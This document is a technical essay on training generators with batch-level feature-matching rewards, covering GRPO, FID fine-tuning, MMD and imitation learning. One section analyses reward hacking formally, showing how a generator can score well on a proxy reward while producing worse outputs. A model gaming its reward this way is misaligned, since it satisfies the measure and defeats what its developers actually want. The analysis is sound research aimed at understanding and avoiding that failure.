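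Better feature matching may not explain the gain in accuracy. Jelassi and colleagues trained on 40,000 samples of raw code, which has no tests and so can't be used for RLVR. Energy-based fine-tuning solved 54.8% of problems in one attempt and supervised fine-tuning solved 50.4%, but their feature-matching losses were almost identical, at 0.320 and 0.321. A feature network with random weights did only modestly worse than the trained one, and a network with 7 billion parameters did no better than one with 1.5 billion. The benefit may come partly from training on the model's own completions, regardless of what the features represent.

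For translation, they used the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and scored the results with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. Energy-based fine-tuning scored 0.725, supervised fine-tuning 0.717 and RLVR 0.697. With a round of supervised fine-tuning first, energy-based fine-tuning scored 0.734 and RLVR 0.724. RLVR was ahead, by 0.195 to 0.185, on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation and was also RLVR's training reward. Some RLVR translations started well and then drifted into lists of versions in other languages.

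Energy-based fine-tuning is slow. One pass through the coding data took half an hour with supervised fine-tuning on one GPU, about 28 hours with RLVR on two, and about 36 hours with energy-based fine-tuning, whose code was not optimised for speed. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from about 55% to 69% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so the benefit didn't fade with size over the range tested.

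### One score for the whole group

Under GRPO, the model learns nothing if every output gets the score of its batch instead of a reward derived for that output, because when all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proves this and reports a ten-step trial in which the gradient was zero at every step.

The aim was to make language models sample from a distribution stated in the prompt. Models are often bad at this even when they can describe the distribution correctly. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8% when told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time.

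Arabi and colleagues split 256 outputs into four groups of 64, scored each group by how far its frequencies were from the target, and compared the four scores to get a usable signal. The median error across most of the training distributions started and ended at 0.55, although some kinds of distribution improved. Each output shares its score with 63 others, so the signal gives very little information about any one of them. The score also penalises chance variation in a group of 64, so even a perfect sampler loses some reward.

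Their solution was to give each output its own reward, based on how common its outcome was among the others:

$$A_i=2\left(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of the outcome, and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is its frequency among the other outputs. If an outcome should occur 30% of the time and none of the other outputs has it, the reward is 0.6. This reward equals $r_j$ without the division by variance if each possible outcome has a feature that is 1 when it occurs and 0 otherwise. With such features, no single output can offset several others, so the reward for extremes disappears.

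This removed 79% of the error beyond sampling noise on those training distributions, and reduced the probability of heads for the biased coin to 4.1%. On kinds of distribution absent from training, the error fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Supervised training on the stated probabilities fitted the training distributions better, but it cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.4% to 48.2%. With the per-output reward, the score was 58.3%.

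GRPO's subtraction of the group average still causes a small error, because that average depends on the output being scored. Arabi and colleagues show that this error pushes the model to concentrate on fewer outcomes. In groups of 64, the best distribution differs from the target by at most 0.016 in the probability it gives any set of outcomes. In groups of two, the best generator always produces the most likely outcome.

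For sentence length, the same calculation gives a wrong average. With groups of $G$ outputs, training on $r_j$ minus the group average would settle at

$$m=\frac{G-1}{G-2}\,\mu$$

For a target of 20 words, that is 30 words in groups of four and 20.3 in groups of 64. A developer can avoid the error by subtracting 20 from each length before calculating the reward, or by using a corrected baseline like the one in energy-based fine-tuning.

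### Replacing part of a large set

The Fréchet distance is harder to divide among outputs because it also depends on the covariance matrix, and FID normally requires about 50,000 images. Li and colleagues avoid both problems by generating 5,000 reference images, replacing 50 of them with new images of the same classes, and calculating the FID of the updated set against 5,000 real images. Each of the 50 new images receives the negative of this FID as its reward. They compare many such replacements, train only on the best-scoring quarter, and regenerate the reference set every ten steps.

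The 50 images in a subset share one reward, so this isn't strictly a reward for single outputs. It still works with policy gradients because different subsets get different scores. The rest of the reference set also stays the same size and mostly cancels out of the comparison. This may be why the method succeeded where the four-group scheme for stated distributions did not, but the tasks are too different to be sure.

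Replacement doesn't remove the incentive to offset errors. Suppose the 5,000 outputs were sentences averaging 10 words and the reward used only the squared distance between means. Fifty new sentences averaging 100 words would lower the penalty by 0.27, while fifty averaging 20 words would lower it by only 0.03. FID's spread term limits this by penalising too much variance, but if the set has too little variance, unusual images help to increase it.

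Li and colleagues used the reward to fine-tune SiT-XL, an image generator trained on ImageNet. After 450 steps, its FID over 50,000 images had fallen from 8.30 to 5.77. The Fréchet distance on features from DINOv2, a network the reward did not use, fell by a similar proportion, from 230.39 to 164.88, so training probably did not just exploit quirks of the Inception features. Training the same generator on ImageReward, which scores each image separately, raised its FID to 34.26 and made its images much less varied.

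The gain depended on the sampler used to generate the images. Training used a sampler that adds random noise at each step, because reinforcement learning needs varied attempts. Li and colleagues found a negligible improvement with the faster deterministic sampler that people normally use.

They therefore tried using reinforcement learning to choose the weights for averaging eight saved versions of the model, rather than to train the generator's parameters directly. Each set of weights received the average reward of the images it produced. Credit for single images no longer matters, since the reward scores a whole generator. This method produced the other FID result in their paper, a fall from 3.74 to 3.52 for the generator EDM2-XS. The gain was smaller for a larger model, EDM2-S, from 2.57 to 2.52.

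In the fine-tuning method, replacing a subset of 50 images worked better than replacing 100 or 200. The size of the reference set had an erratic effect, with 7,500 images giving worse results than 5,000 or even 2,500, so the best settings may not carry over to other generators.

### Closing a gap between two averages

The same derivation works when both averages come from the model being trained. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to make a language model answer two prompts equally well when they differ only in a person's race or gender and that difference is irrelevant to the question. Their method, reward expectation matching, penalises half the squared gap between a reward model's average scores for the two sets of answers.

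For each answer to the first prompt, the method adds this correction to the usual GRPO reward:

$$-\alpha\left(\bar r_{-i}-\bar r'\right)\left(r_i-\bar r_{-i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's score, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt, $\bar r'$ is the average for the second prompt, and $\alpha$ is now the weight of the correction, set to 0.1. If the averages are 10 and 8, an answer to the first prompt that scores 12 loses 0.4, and an answer to the second that scores 10 gains 0.4.

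On its own, this correction would reward worse answers to the first prompt as much as better answers to the second. The usual quality reward discourages the worse answers, and in the experiments the corrected models scored about as well on unrelated prompts as a model trained without the correction.

Matching the two averages fell short, partly because the scores weren't comparable between groups. The reward model scored the same answer about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described a white person instead of a black one, or a man instead of a woman, so the answers could be unequal even when the average scores matched. After training, some answers still differed in substance or mentioned the person's identity for no reason.

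Demir and colleagues then scored both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "she" and "he" in the answers written for the other prompt. Any constant preference for one prompt then cancels out. Three language models acting as judges rated this version highest for equal treatment. Every method the researchers tried slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it. Both versions compare only averages, so the improvement came from a more comparable score. The experiment does not show whether also matching the spread of scores would have helped.

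## When matching averages is enough, and when it is not

Whether matching averages is enough depends on what the developer wants from the outputs. Suppose a publisher will pay a fixed price per word to translate generated news sentences. For a given number of sentences, the bill depends only on their average length, so a batch of 1-word and 39-word sentences costs as much to translate as real news with the same average. That batch would be useless to a publisher who wants people to read the sentences.

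### When value is a weighted sum of the features

Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching averages is enough in cases like the translation bill. They wanted a program to learn from an expert, such as a driver, whose goals nobody could write down exactly. They assumed the driver's reward was a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of known features such as whether the car had just crashed or was in the middle lane.

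The driver's expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of the features' expected totals. If the learner's expected totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its expected reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The number of demonstrations needed grows slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on how many situations the driver can face.

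A learner can match the expert's averages without behaving like the expert. Abbeel and Ng's method can produce several policies and choose one at random at the start of each drive. If the only feature were the car's position across the road, a learner that stayed in the left lane on half its drives and the right lane on the other half would have the same average as an expert who always used the middle lane.

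The same reasoning gives a guarantee for the batch-level reward. Suppose the value of an output is $v(x)=\sum_k w_k f_k(x)$, plus any constant. The generator's average value then differs from the reference population's by $\sum_k w_k(m_k-\mu_k)$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\sigma_k$ gives

$$\sum_k (w_k\sigma_k)\cdot\frac{m_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares, so

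$$\left|E_{\text{gen}}[v]-E_{\text{ref}}[v]\right|\le\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2}\;\sqrt{D_{\text{batch}}}$$

where $D_{\text{batch}}=\sum_k (m_k-\mu_k)^2/\sigma_k^2$ is the penalty in a large batch.

Suppose an editor deducts one point for each word in a sentence and ten points for each letter in its average word length. The standard deviations of these features are 8 words and 0.5 letters, so the first factor is $\sqrt{8^2+5^2}$, or about 9.4 points. If a generator's penalty is 0.01, the second factor is $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, so its average score is within 0.94 points of the average for real news.

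The bound holds for any distribution shape and any correlation between the features, and the developer can train the generator without knowing the editor's weights. If the features are uncorrelated, the first factor equals the standard deviation of the editor's score among real sentences. A penalty of 0.01 then means the generator's average score is within a tenth of a standard deviation of the real average. This is a good argument for dividing by the variance, since doing so measures errors relative to the natural variation in value.

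### Values that averages miss

Now suppose readers find a sentence worse the further its length is from 20 words, so that its value is $-(\text{length}-20)^2$. Sentences in real news have an average value of −64, the negative of the variance in their length. Sentences from the generator that writes only 1 or 39 words have an average value of −361. Both sets have an average length of 20 words, so both get a batch-level penalty of zero.

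Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens gradually as the reward departs from a weighted sum of the features. If a weighted sum is within $\eta$ of the reward for every output, matching the averages leaves a loss of at most $2\eta$. But no straight line approximates this curve well. For lengths from 1 to 39 words, the best line is constant at −180.5 and is off by 180.5 at 1, 20 and 39 words. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of up to 361, and the actual loss here is 297.

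Matching feature averages guarantees the same average value if the value function is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, but not otherwise. For any other value function, a generator can shift probability between outputs to lower the average value while keeping every feature average the same. This assumes a finite set of possible outputs, all of which occur at least occasionally in the reference population. With sentence length, for example, a generator could change 2% of its sentences from 20 words to 19 or 21, half each way. The average length would stay the same, but the average value would fall by 0.02.

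The developer can repair this case by adding the square of the length as a second feature. The value is $-\text{length}^2+40\times\text{length}-400$, a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant, so a variance term would detect the generator whose outputs are 1 or 39 words long.

Common measures of text quality can combine both kinds of value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes reward models in which a language model turns a text into features (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B) and a weighted sum of the features gives the score. Matching the average of every feature would therefore preserve the average score. But the probability that a person prefers one text to another is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. Against a text that scores 0, a generator that always scores 1 would win 73% of the time. A generator that scores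 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise has the same average score but would win only 55% of the time.

Some properties can only be measured across many outputs. For example, someone building a news archive may want few duplicates, but a score for one sentence can't measure how often the generator repeats it.

### Choosing the most random match

Many generators can match the same averages, so a developer needs a way to choose between them. One approach, maximum-entropy matching, selects the most random distribution that fits those averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) traces a version of it to work by Ziebart and colleagues from 2008 onwards. Like Abbeel and Ng, they faced the ambiguity that many policies match an expert's averages and many rewards could explain the expert's behaviour.

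The most random match has the form

$$P(x)\propto\exp\left(\sum_k w_k f_k(x)\right)$$

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this formula for an agent's paths through an environment and explains how to find the weights. The gradient for each weight is the difference between the expert's average for that feature and the model's, so training stops when the averages match.

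In Ziebart's later "causal" version, each action can depend on the past but not on future events. This matters when the environment is random. A text generator chooses every word itself, so the two versions are the same for text.

If sentence length is the only feature and its target average is 20 words, the formula gives $P(\text{length})\propto 0.95^{\text{length}}$. The most common length is one word, about half the sentences have fewer than 14 words, and nearly 5% have more than 60. The average value under the squared-distance rule is −380, slightly worse than for the 1-or-39-word generator. Adding variance as a second target makes the distribution roughly a bell curve, with an average value of −64.

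Maximum entropy leaves everything outside the feature list random. If the outputs are strings of words, the most random match is random words with the lengths just described. For text, it is better to start from a language model and choose the closest distribution that has the right averages. Training on the batch-level reward approaches this distribution as its KL penalty weakens. The sentences then remain about as fluent as the language model's other sentences with the same features.

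A maximum entropy model predicts every population with the target averages equally well, and any other model would predict at least one of them worse. The predictions are equally good because the logarithm of $P(x)$ is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so its average is the same for all of these populations. This guarantee is useful to someone who knows only the averages, but it does not mean that the outputs are valuable.

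### When equal averages mean equal distributions

With enough features, equal averages can imply that two distributions are identical. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) shows that this holds if weighted sums of the features can approximate every bounded continuous function. The guarantee for linear value functions then extends to all bounded continuous ones, although approximating some of them may require very large weights.

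No finite list of feature averages can identify every distribution over text. A distribution over $N$ possible outputs has $N-1$ free probabilities, so $d$ averages can identify every such distribution only if $d\ge N-1$. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{32}$ possible eight-word strings, so identifying every distribution over them would require at least $10^{32}-1$ averages.

Kernels make it possible to use infinitely many features without listing them. A kernel $k(x,y)$ is a measure of similarity between two outputs that equals the inner product of their feature vectors, even if those vectors are infinitely long. The squared distance between the average feature vectors is then

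$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent generated outputs, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent real ones. Statisticians call its square root the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. They call a kernel characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The kernel $f(x)f(y)/\sigma^2$ gives the batch-level penalty for $f$. It isn't characteristic, because it has only one feature. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-(f(x)-f(y))^2/2h^2)$, is characteristic for the distribution of $f$, because its hidden features involve every power of $f$. The width $h$ sets how close two values of $f$ must be to count as similar.

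The table compares several generators with real news whose lengths follow a bell curve with mean 20 and standard deviation 8. The last column uses a Gaussian kernel with a width of 8 words.

| Generated sentence lengths | Penalty on the mean | Penalty with the spread term | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of 1 word, half of 39 | 0 | 1.89 | 0.73 |
| All of 20 words | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Half of 12 words, half of 28 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |
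| Two thirds of 20 words, the rest about 6 or 34 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Same bell curve as real news | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth generator also matches the skewness and kurtosis of real news, but its squared MMD is still slightly above zero. In batches of 38 sentences, sampling error alone would give a perfect copy an average score of 0.011.

A characteristic kernel guarantees that only a perfect match scores exactly zero, but it doesn't guarantee that serious failures get large penalties. With a kernel width of 80 words instead of 8, a generator that writes only 20-word sentences has a squared MMD of 0.00007. A generator with the right bell curve but an average one word too high has a squared MMD of 0.00015, so the penalty for collapse is about half the penalty for a one-word error in the mean. With a width of 8 words, the penalty for collapse is about 54 times as large as the penalty for that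 error.

Like the simpler rewards, a Gaussian kernel on sentence length also can't tell a news sentence from twenty random words.

Researchers also express this idea in terms of scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a score to a predicted distribution based on the actual outcome, and it is strictly proper if only the true distribution gets the best expected score. Jelassi and colleagues show that their feature-matching loss is strictly proper if the features are rich enough. In their simplest example, a model predicts one token and each possible token has its own feature, so matching the average features means matching every token's probability.

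For longer completions, they suggest that thousands of neural-network activations come close to being rich enough. By the counting argument, these activations can't identify every distribution, but they may do well when a prompt has only one sensible completion. Before whitening, the feature vectors all have the same length, and an average of such vectors can have that length only if they are all identical. So if the real completion is always the same, a generator can match its features on average only by matching them every time.

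### Critics of limited size

In a GAN, the discriminator, or critic, learns which features best separate generated from real examples, so it is harder to game than the batch-level reward, which uses a fixed list of features. If a critic could use only weighted sums of those fixed features, with weights $w_k$ scaled so that $\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2=1$, the largest difference in averages it could find would be $\sqrt{D_{\text{batch}}}$.

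Even an adaptive critic of limited size can miss a lack of variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a critic with $p$ parameters can't distinguish a distribution from a sample of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ of its members by more than $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A generator could therefore pass by just repeating that many real examples.

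The proof uses the fact that critics with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so it is enough to check a finite number of representative critics. For each one, the average score over a random sample is probably close to the average over the whole population. If the sample is large enough, this is true for all the representatives at once, so the two averages are close for every critic of that size. Giving the critic more real examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

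For a critic with a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million examples. A generator with that much variety would be fine for many purposes, so the theorem is less worrying for large critics than it sounds. But 100 million is only an upper limit on how many examples the generator needs to pass, and it may need far fewer. With $d$ fixed features, the finite-support constructions need at most $d+1$ examples to match the means exactly.

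A stronger distance creates a different problem, because estimates of it from samples can be misleading. Arora and colleagues studied the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions using every function that changes at no more than a fixed rate. They used a high-dimensional Gaussian as the real distribution and estimated distances from samples, as developers must in practice. A perfect generator had an estimated distance of more than 1, although its true distance was zero. A generator that had memorised its training examples appeared almost perfect, although its true distance was more than 1. Avoiding these errors would take a number of samples that grows faster than any power of the dimension.

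A limited critic doesn't have this problem, because its measurements on a moderately large sample are close to those on the whole population. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a small distance may then mean either that the distributions are close or that the critic is too weak to find the difference.

Arora and colleagues also prove that a generator can defeat the critic, but they caution that a simple training algorithm might not find such a generator.

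### Hackable rewards

A failure like the 1-or-39-word generator is possible whenever the reward and the developer's values rank two generators in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this into a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the values of a policy $\pi$ under two rewards. The rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

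$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic alone a higher score than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is not hackable, because it never gives a worse result a higher score.

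That second proxy works because the robot has only a few fixed options. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem concerns sets of policies that include every small adjustment to at least one policy, such as the set of all stochastic policies. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy.

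The proof relies on expected reward being linear in visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. For a generator that produces one text at a time, the visit counts are the probabilities of the texts. The sample-level reward is an average over texts, so it is linear in those probabilities and the theorem applies. The batch-level reward squares its averages, which makes it nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

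*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a different proof of the theorem, part of which doesn't need linearity. If a small change to a policy raises one reward and lowers the other, then moving the policy slightly in that direction and slightly in the opposite direction gives two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. This argument also applies to the batch-level reward, but the rest of the proof uses linear visit counts, so the full theorem doesn't carry over.

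A separate argument shows that the batch-level reward is nevertheless hackable in almost every realistic case. Suppose two generators have the same penalty but differ in value, and both give every possible output some probability. Some small change to the better one always raises its penalty, because the penalty is a convex function of the probabilities and so has no peak among such generators. If value changes continuously with the probabilities and the change is small enough, the altered generator is still better, but the reward ranks it below the other.

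The exception is a developer whose values depend only on the penalty. Suppose the developer is equally happy with any penalty up to 1 and less happy as it rises further. The reward never scores a generator higher than one this developer considers better, but the two rankings still differ, because the reward is higher for a penalty of 0 than for 0.5 and the developer is equally happy with both. So the theorem's conclusion can fail for rewards that aren't linear, though only if the developer cares about nothing but the feature averages.

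A reward can be hackable and still provide a useful guarantee. Other things being equal, the editor who deducts points for length prefers an average of 18 words to an average of 20, but the reward is higher at 20. This disagreement makes the pair hackable, even though a generator with a small penalty can't score much worse than real news.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a similar criticism and argues that a definition should include a threshold for the true reward, with hacking occurring only below it. Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition another way, by ignoring reversals when the difference in true value is small. For the editor, any two generators with penalties of at most 0.01 differ by at most 1.9 points on average, so the reward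 can't cause a larger reversal between them.

Choosing from a fixed list, such as ten saved versions of a generator, is also less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies always has a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition they had missed, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A safe proxy therefore exists for each list that meets this condition, but the result gives no reason to expect the class-mean reward to be one.

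### Matching the distribution of returns

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee concerns the expected return, the average total reward over many attempts. Two drivers can have the same average even if one is consistently adequate and the other is usually excellent but sometimes crashes. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) therefore tried to match the whole distribution of returns, so that a learner would also copy an expert's attitude to risk.

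They measured the error with the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions. If the error is $\varepsilon$, the average returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the averages of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns differ by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With an error of 0.01, for example, the averages of the worst 5% of returns differ by at most 0.2. Matching the exact probability of every return is a stronger goal, but they prove it can require exponentially many demonstrations.

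Matching the distribution of returns requires the learner to remember more than ordinary imitation does. Suppose chance gives a player 0 or 1 point in the first round of a game, and the player chooses 0 or 1 in the second. An expert who always chooses the opposite of the first result finishes every game with exactly 1 point. An imitator that forgets the first result and chooses at random takes each action equally often and also averages 1 point, but it finishes with 0 or 2 points half the time. Its return distribution is at a distance of 0.5 from the expert's, and changing its action probabilities doesn't reduce that distance. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a gap of at least this size can occur in problems with only three steps.

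To solve this, they let the learner's choice depend on the reward it has accumulated so far, rounded to limit the number of cases. They tested this on 50 randomly generated problems with two states, two actions and five steps, using experts whose choices depended on the past. The table gives the average error in the return distribution for two methods. Both copy the expert's choices directly, but only the second keeps track of accumulated reward.

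| Demonstrations | Ordinary imitation | Imitation with accumulated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.081 |
| 300 | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.005 |

Ordinary imitation hardly improved after 300 demonstrations, because more data couldn't make up for the information it left out. When the expert's choices depended only on the current state and step, ordinary imitation did slightly better, with an error of 0.003 compared with 0.004 after 10,000 demonstrations.

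Coarse rounding removed part of the gain. When Lazzati and Metelli rounded rewards to the nearest 0.5 instead of 0.05, the error after 10,000 demonstrations rose from 0.005 to 0.022.

The problems were tiny, and the learner knew the expert's reward function. If the reward is unknown, the learner has to match the return distribution for every possible reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a moderate number of demonstrations is enough for this if the learner knows how the environment works, but they don't give a practical algorithm.

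For a text generator, the equivalent would be to match the whole distribution of a known score instead of its average. This would catch a generator whose average score depends on a few excellent texts. But a score is still a single feature, so generated texts could match the distribution perfectly and still differ in ways the score doesn't measure.

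## Experiments that optimise feature statistics directly

The largest experiments on matching feature statistics come from image generation, where researchers have trained generators to minimise the Fréchet distance. An image generator's pixels change smoothly with its parameters, so training can adjust the features of each output directly. A text generator chooses whole words, so it needs the per-output rewards described earlier.

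These experiments optimise objectives that only resemble the class-mean reward. The Fréchet distance also has a spread term, and most of the versions below don't divide by the variance of the real features.

### Early training with small batches

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, added FID to the usual training loss of three GANs. Calculating FID was slow because it required the square root of a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix. They generated only 128 images per step, so the generated features varied along at most 127 directions, and a 128-by-128 matrix was enough to get the same result. Each calculation then took 0.23 seconds instead of 12, which saved about 13 days over 100,000 training steps.

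The extra loss lowered the FID of a GAN called SNGAN from 21.81 to 11.48 on CIFAR10, and the other two GANs also improved. All three kept their discriminators. When Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed SNGAN's discriminator after 1,000 steps, its images developed unrealistic artifacts. Images from Glow, a generator with no discriminator, developed them too. FID evidently didn't penalise those artifacts enough.

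They then trained a larger GAN, BigGAN, on FID alone. Some images improved. A bird without a beak gained something like one, and a headless dog gained ears, eyes or a head. But some versions of the dog had two heads.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj suggest that the mean term caused this. If an Inception feature responds to heads and the generated images have too few on average, adding a head lowers the penalty, even on a dog that already has one. Similarly, a few very long sentences can correct a low average sentence length. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj didn't check which features had changed, so their explanation is a hypothesis.

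### Population statistics from small batches

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues tried the same idea on much stronger generators and found that small batches made the results worse. They fine-tuned pMF-B, a 118-million-parameter model that generates an image in one step, on batches of 1,024 images. When they calculated the Fréchet distance from each batch alone, FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84, even though the training was meant to lower it.

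The likely reason is that 1,024 images are too few, since a batch of that size has no variance in at least 1,025 of the 2,048 feature directions, even if the generator is perfect. Suppose the features are independent and Gaussian, and let $s$ be the generator's standard deviation as a fraction of the real one. At this batch size, the expected spread term is about $1+s^2-1.32s$ per feature, which is lowest at $s=0.66$, so the batch estimate favours outputs with about a third less spread than real images. Inception features are correlated and have unequal variances, so the exact figure doesn't carry over, but the bias is in the same direction. SNGAN probably benefited anyway because it started much further from real images and kept its discriminator.

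Yang and colleagues solved the problem by calculating the statistics from many more images than they used for each update. They call the method FD-loss. One version keeps a queue of recent features:

1. Before training, generate a large set of images, such as 50,000, and store their features.
2. At each step, generate 1,024 new images, add their features to the queue and drop the oldest 1,024.
3. Calculate the Fréchet distance between the whole queue and the real images, whose mean and covariance are already known.
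4. Update the generator using only the new images, treating the older features as constants.

The other version replaces the queue with a moving average of the statistics. For the mean, the update is

$$\mu_t=\beta\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

The same rule updates the average product of each pair of features. Subtracting the product of the two features' means gives their covariance. With $\beta=0.999$, each new batch contributes 0.1% of the estimate.

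Both versions worked well. After the equivalent of 50 ImageNet epochs, the FID was 1.05 with a queue of 5,000, 0.89 with a queue of 50,000, and 0.81 with the moving average at $\beta=0.999$. A queue of 500,000 did worse, at 1.22.

Yang and colleagues attribute that decline to stale features, since the oldest ones in the long queue were generated about 490 updates earlier. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the moving average worked much better even though its features are about 1,000 updates old on average, compared with about 240 in the long queue.

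### Where each update moves an output

For a single feature, differentiating the Fréchet distance shows that each update pushes an output towards its own target:

$$\text{target}_i=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{s}\,(f_i-m)$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the generator's mean and standard deviation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the real ones. The sample-level reward would push every output towards $\mu$, and so causes collapse. The Fréchet distance instead pushes outputs apart when they vary too little. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent rule for many features.

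This rule shifts and stretches a distribution but doesn't change its shape. Suppose sentence length could vary smoothly, and half of a generator's sentences had 6 words and half had 14. The mean would be 10 and the standard deviation 4. If real news had a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8, the targets would be 12 and 28 words. Training would end with the two-cluster batch that has a Fréchet distance of zero and no sentence of average length. In a real generator all the outputs share parameters, so they can't move independently and the shape may change during training, even though the loss doesn't reward a change.

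### FDr6

An FID of 0.81 is lower than the FID of real photographs. ImageNet's validation images, which are separate from its training images, have an FID of 1.68 against the training set. Yet people can easily tell the generated images from real ones. The generated images can score lower because FD-loss directly optimises them to match the training set's mean and covariance, whereas a separate set of real photographs has a slightly different mean and covariance.

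Yang and colleagues therefore proposed a score that covers several feature networks. For each network $\phi$, they divide the generator's distance by the distance for real validation images:

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi=\frac{FD_\phi(\text{generated},\ \text{training set})}{FD_\phi(\text{validation},\ \text{training set})}$$

FDr6 is the average of this ratio over six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP and CLIP. Some learned from class labels, some from images alone, and SigLIP and CLIP from images with captions. Real validation images score exactly 1 on each network.

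The Fréchet distance is a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 means the generated images are about 1.4 times as far from the training set, not "twice as far" as Yang and colleagues interpret it. The average also depends heavily on whichever networks give the largest ratios. For pMF-B before fine-tuning, SigLIP and CLIP account for two thirds of the total.

FDr6 exposed failures that FID missed. With the queue of 500,000, FID improved from 3.31 to 1.22, but FDr6 worsened from 13.70 to 17.67.

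### Training on different features

The main experiment trained copies of pMF-B on features from different networks and scored each copy on all six networks. None of the copies in the table trained on CLIP features, so the CLIP column is the fairest comparison.

| Features used in training | FID | SigLIP ratio | CLIP ratio | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
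| Inception | 0.81 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception features cut FID by three quarters but FDr6 by only a fifth. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID but cut FDr6 by more than half. A developer choosing between the two generators by FID would pick the Inception-trained one, which did much worse on DINOv2, SigLIP and CLIP features. Yang and colleagues also thought its images looked worse, with poorer object structure, though still better than the original model's.

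Part of SigLIP's advantage comes from including the training features in the score, since the SigLIP ratio alone accounts for 58% of the fall in FDr6. But the average of the other five ratios also fell, from 10.23 to 6.30 (38%). For the generator trained on Inception features, the average of the five non-Inception ratios fell by 20%. SigLIP training therefore helped more, on average, on features it didn't optimise, even though it made the Inception and ConvNeXt ratios worse.

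The generators did not collapse in these experiments. Yang and colleagues also measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover. In a longer run on Inception features, pMF-B's recall rose from 0.52 to 0.67 and its precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Both moved closer to the scores of real validation images, which are 0.66 for recall and 0.75 for precision. The spread term probably accounts for much of the extra variety, and the batch-level class-mean reward has no such term.

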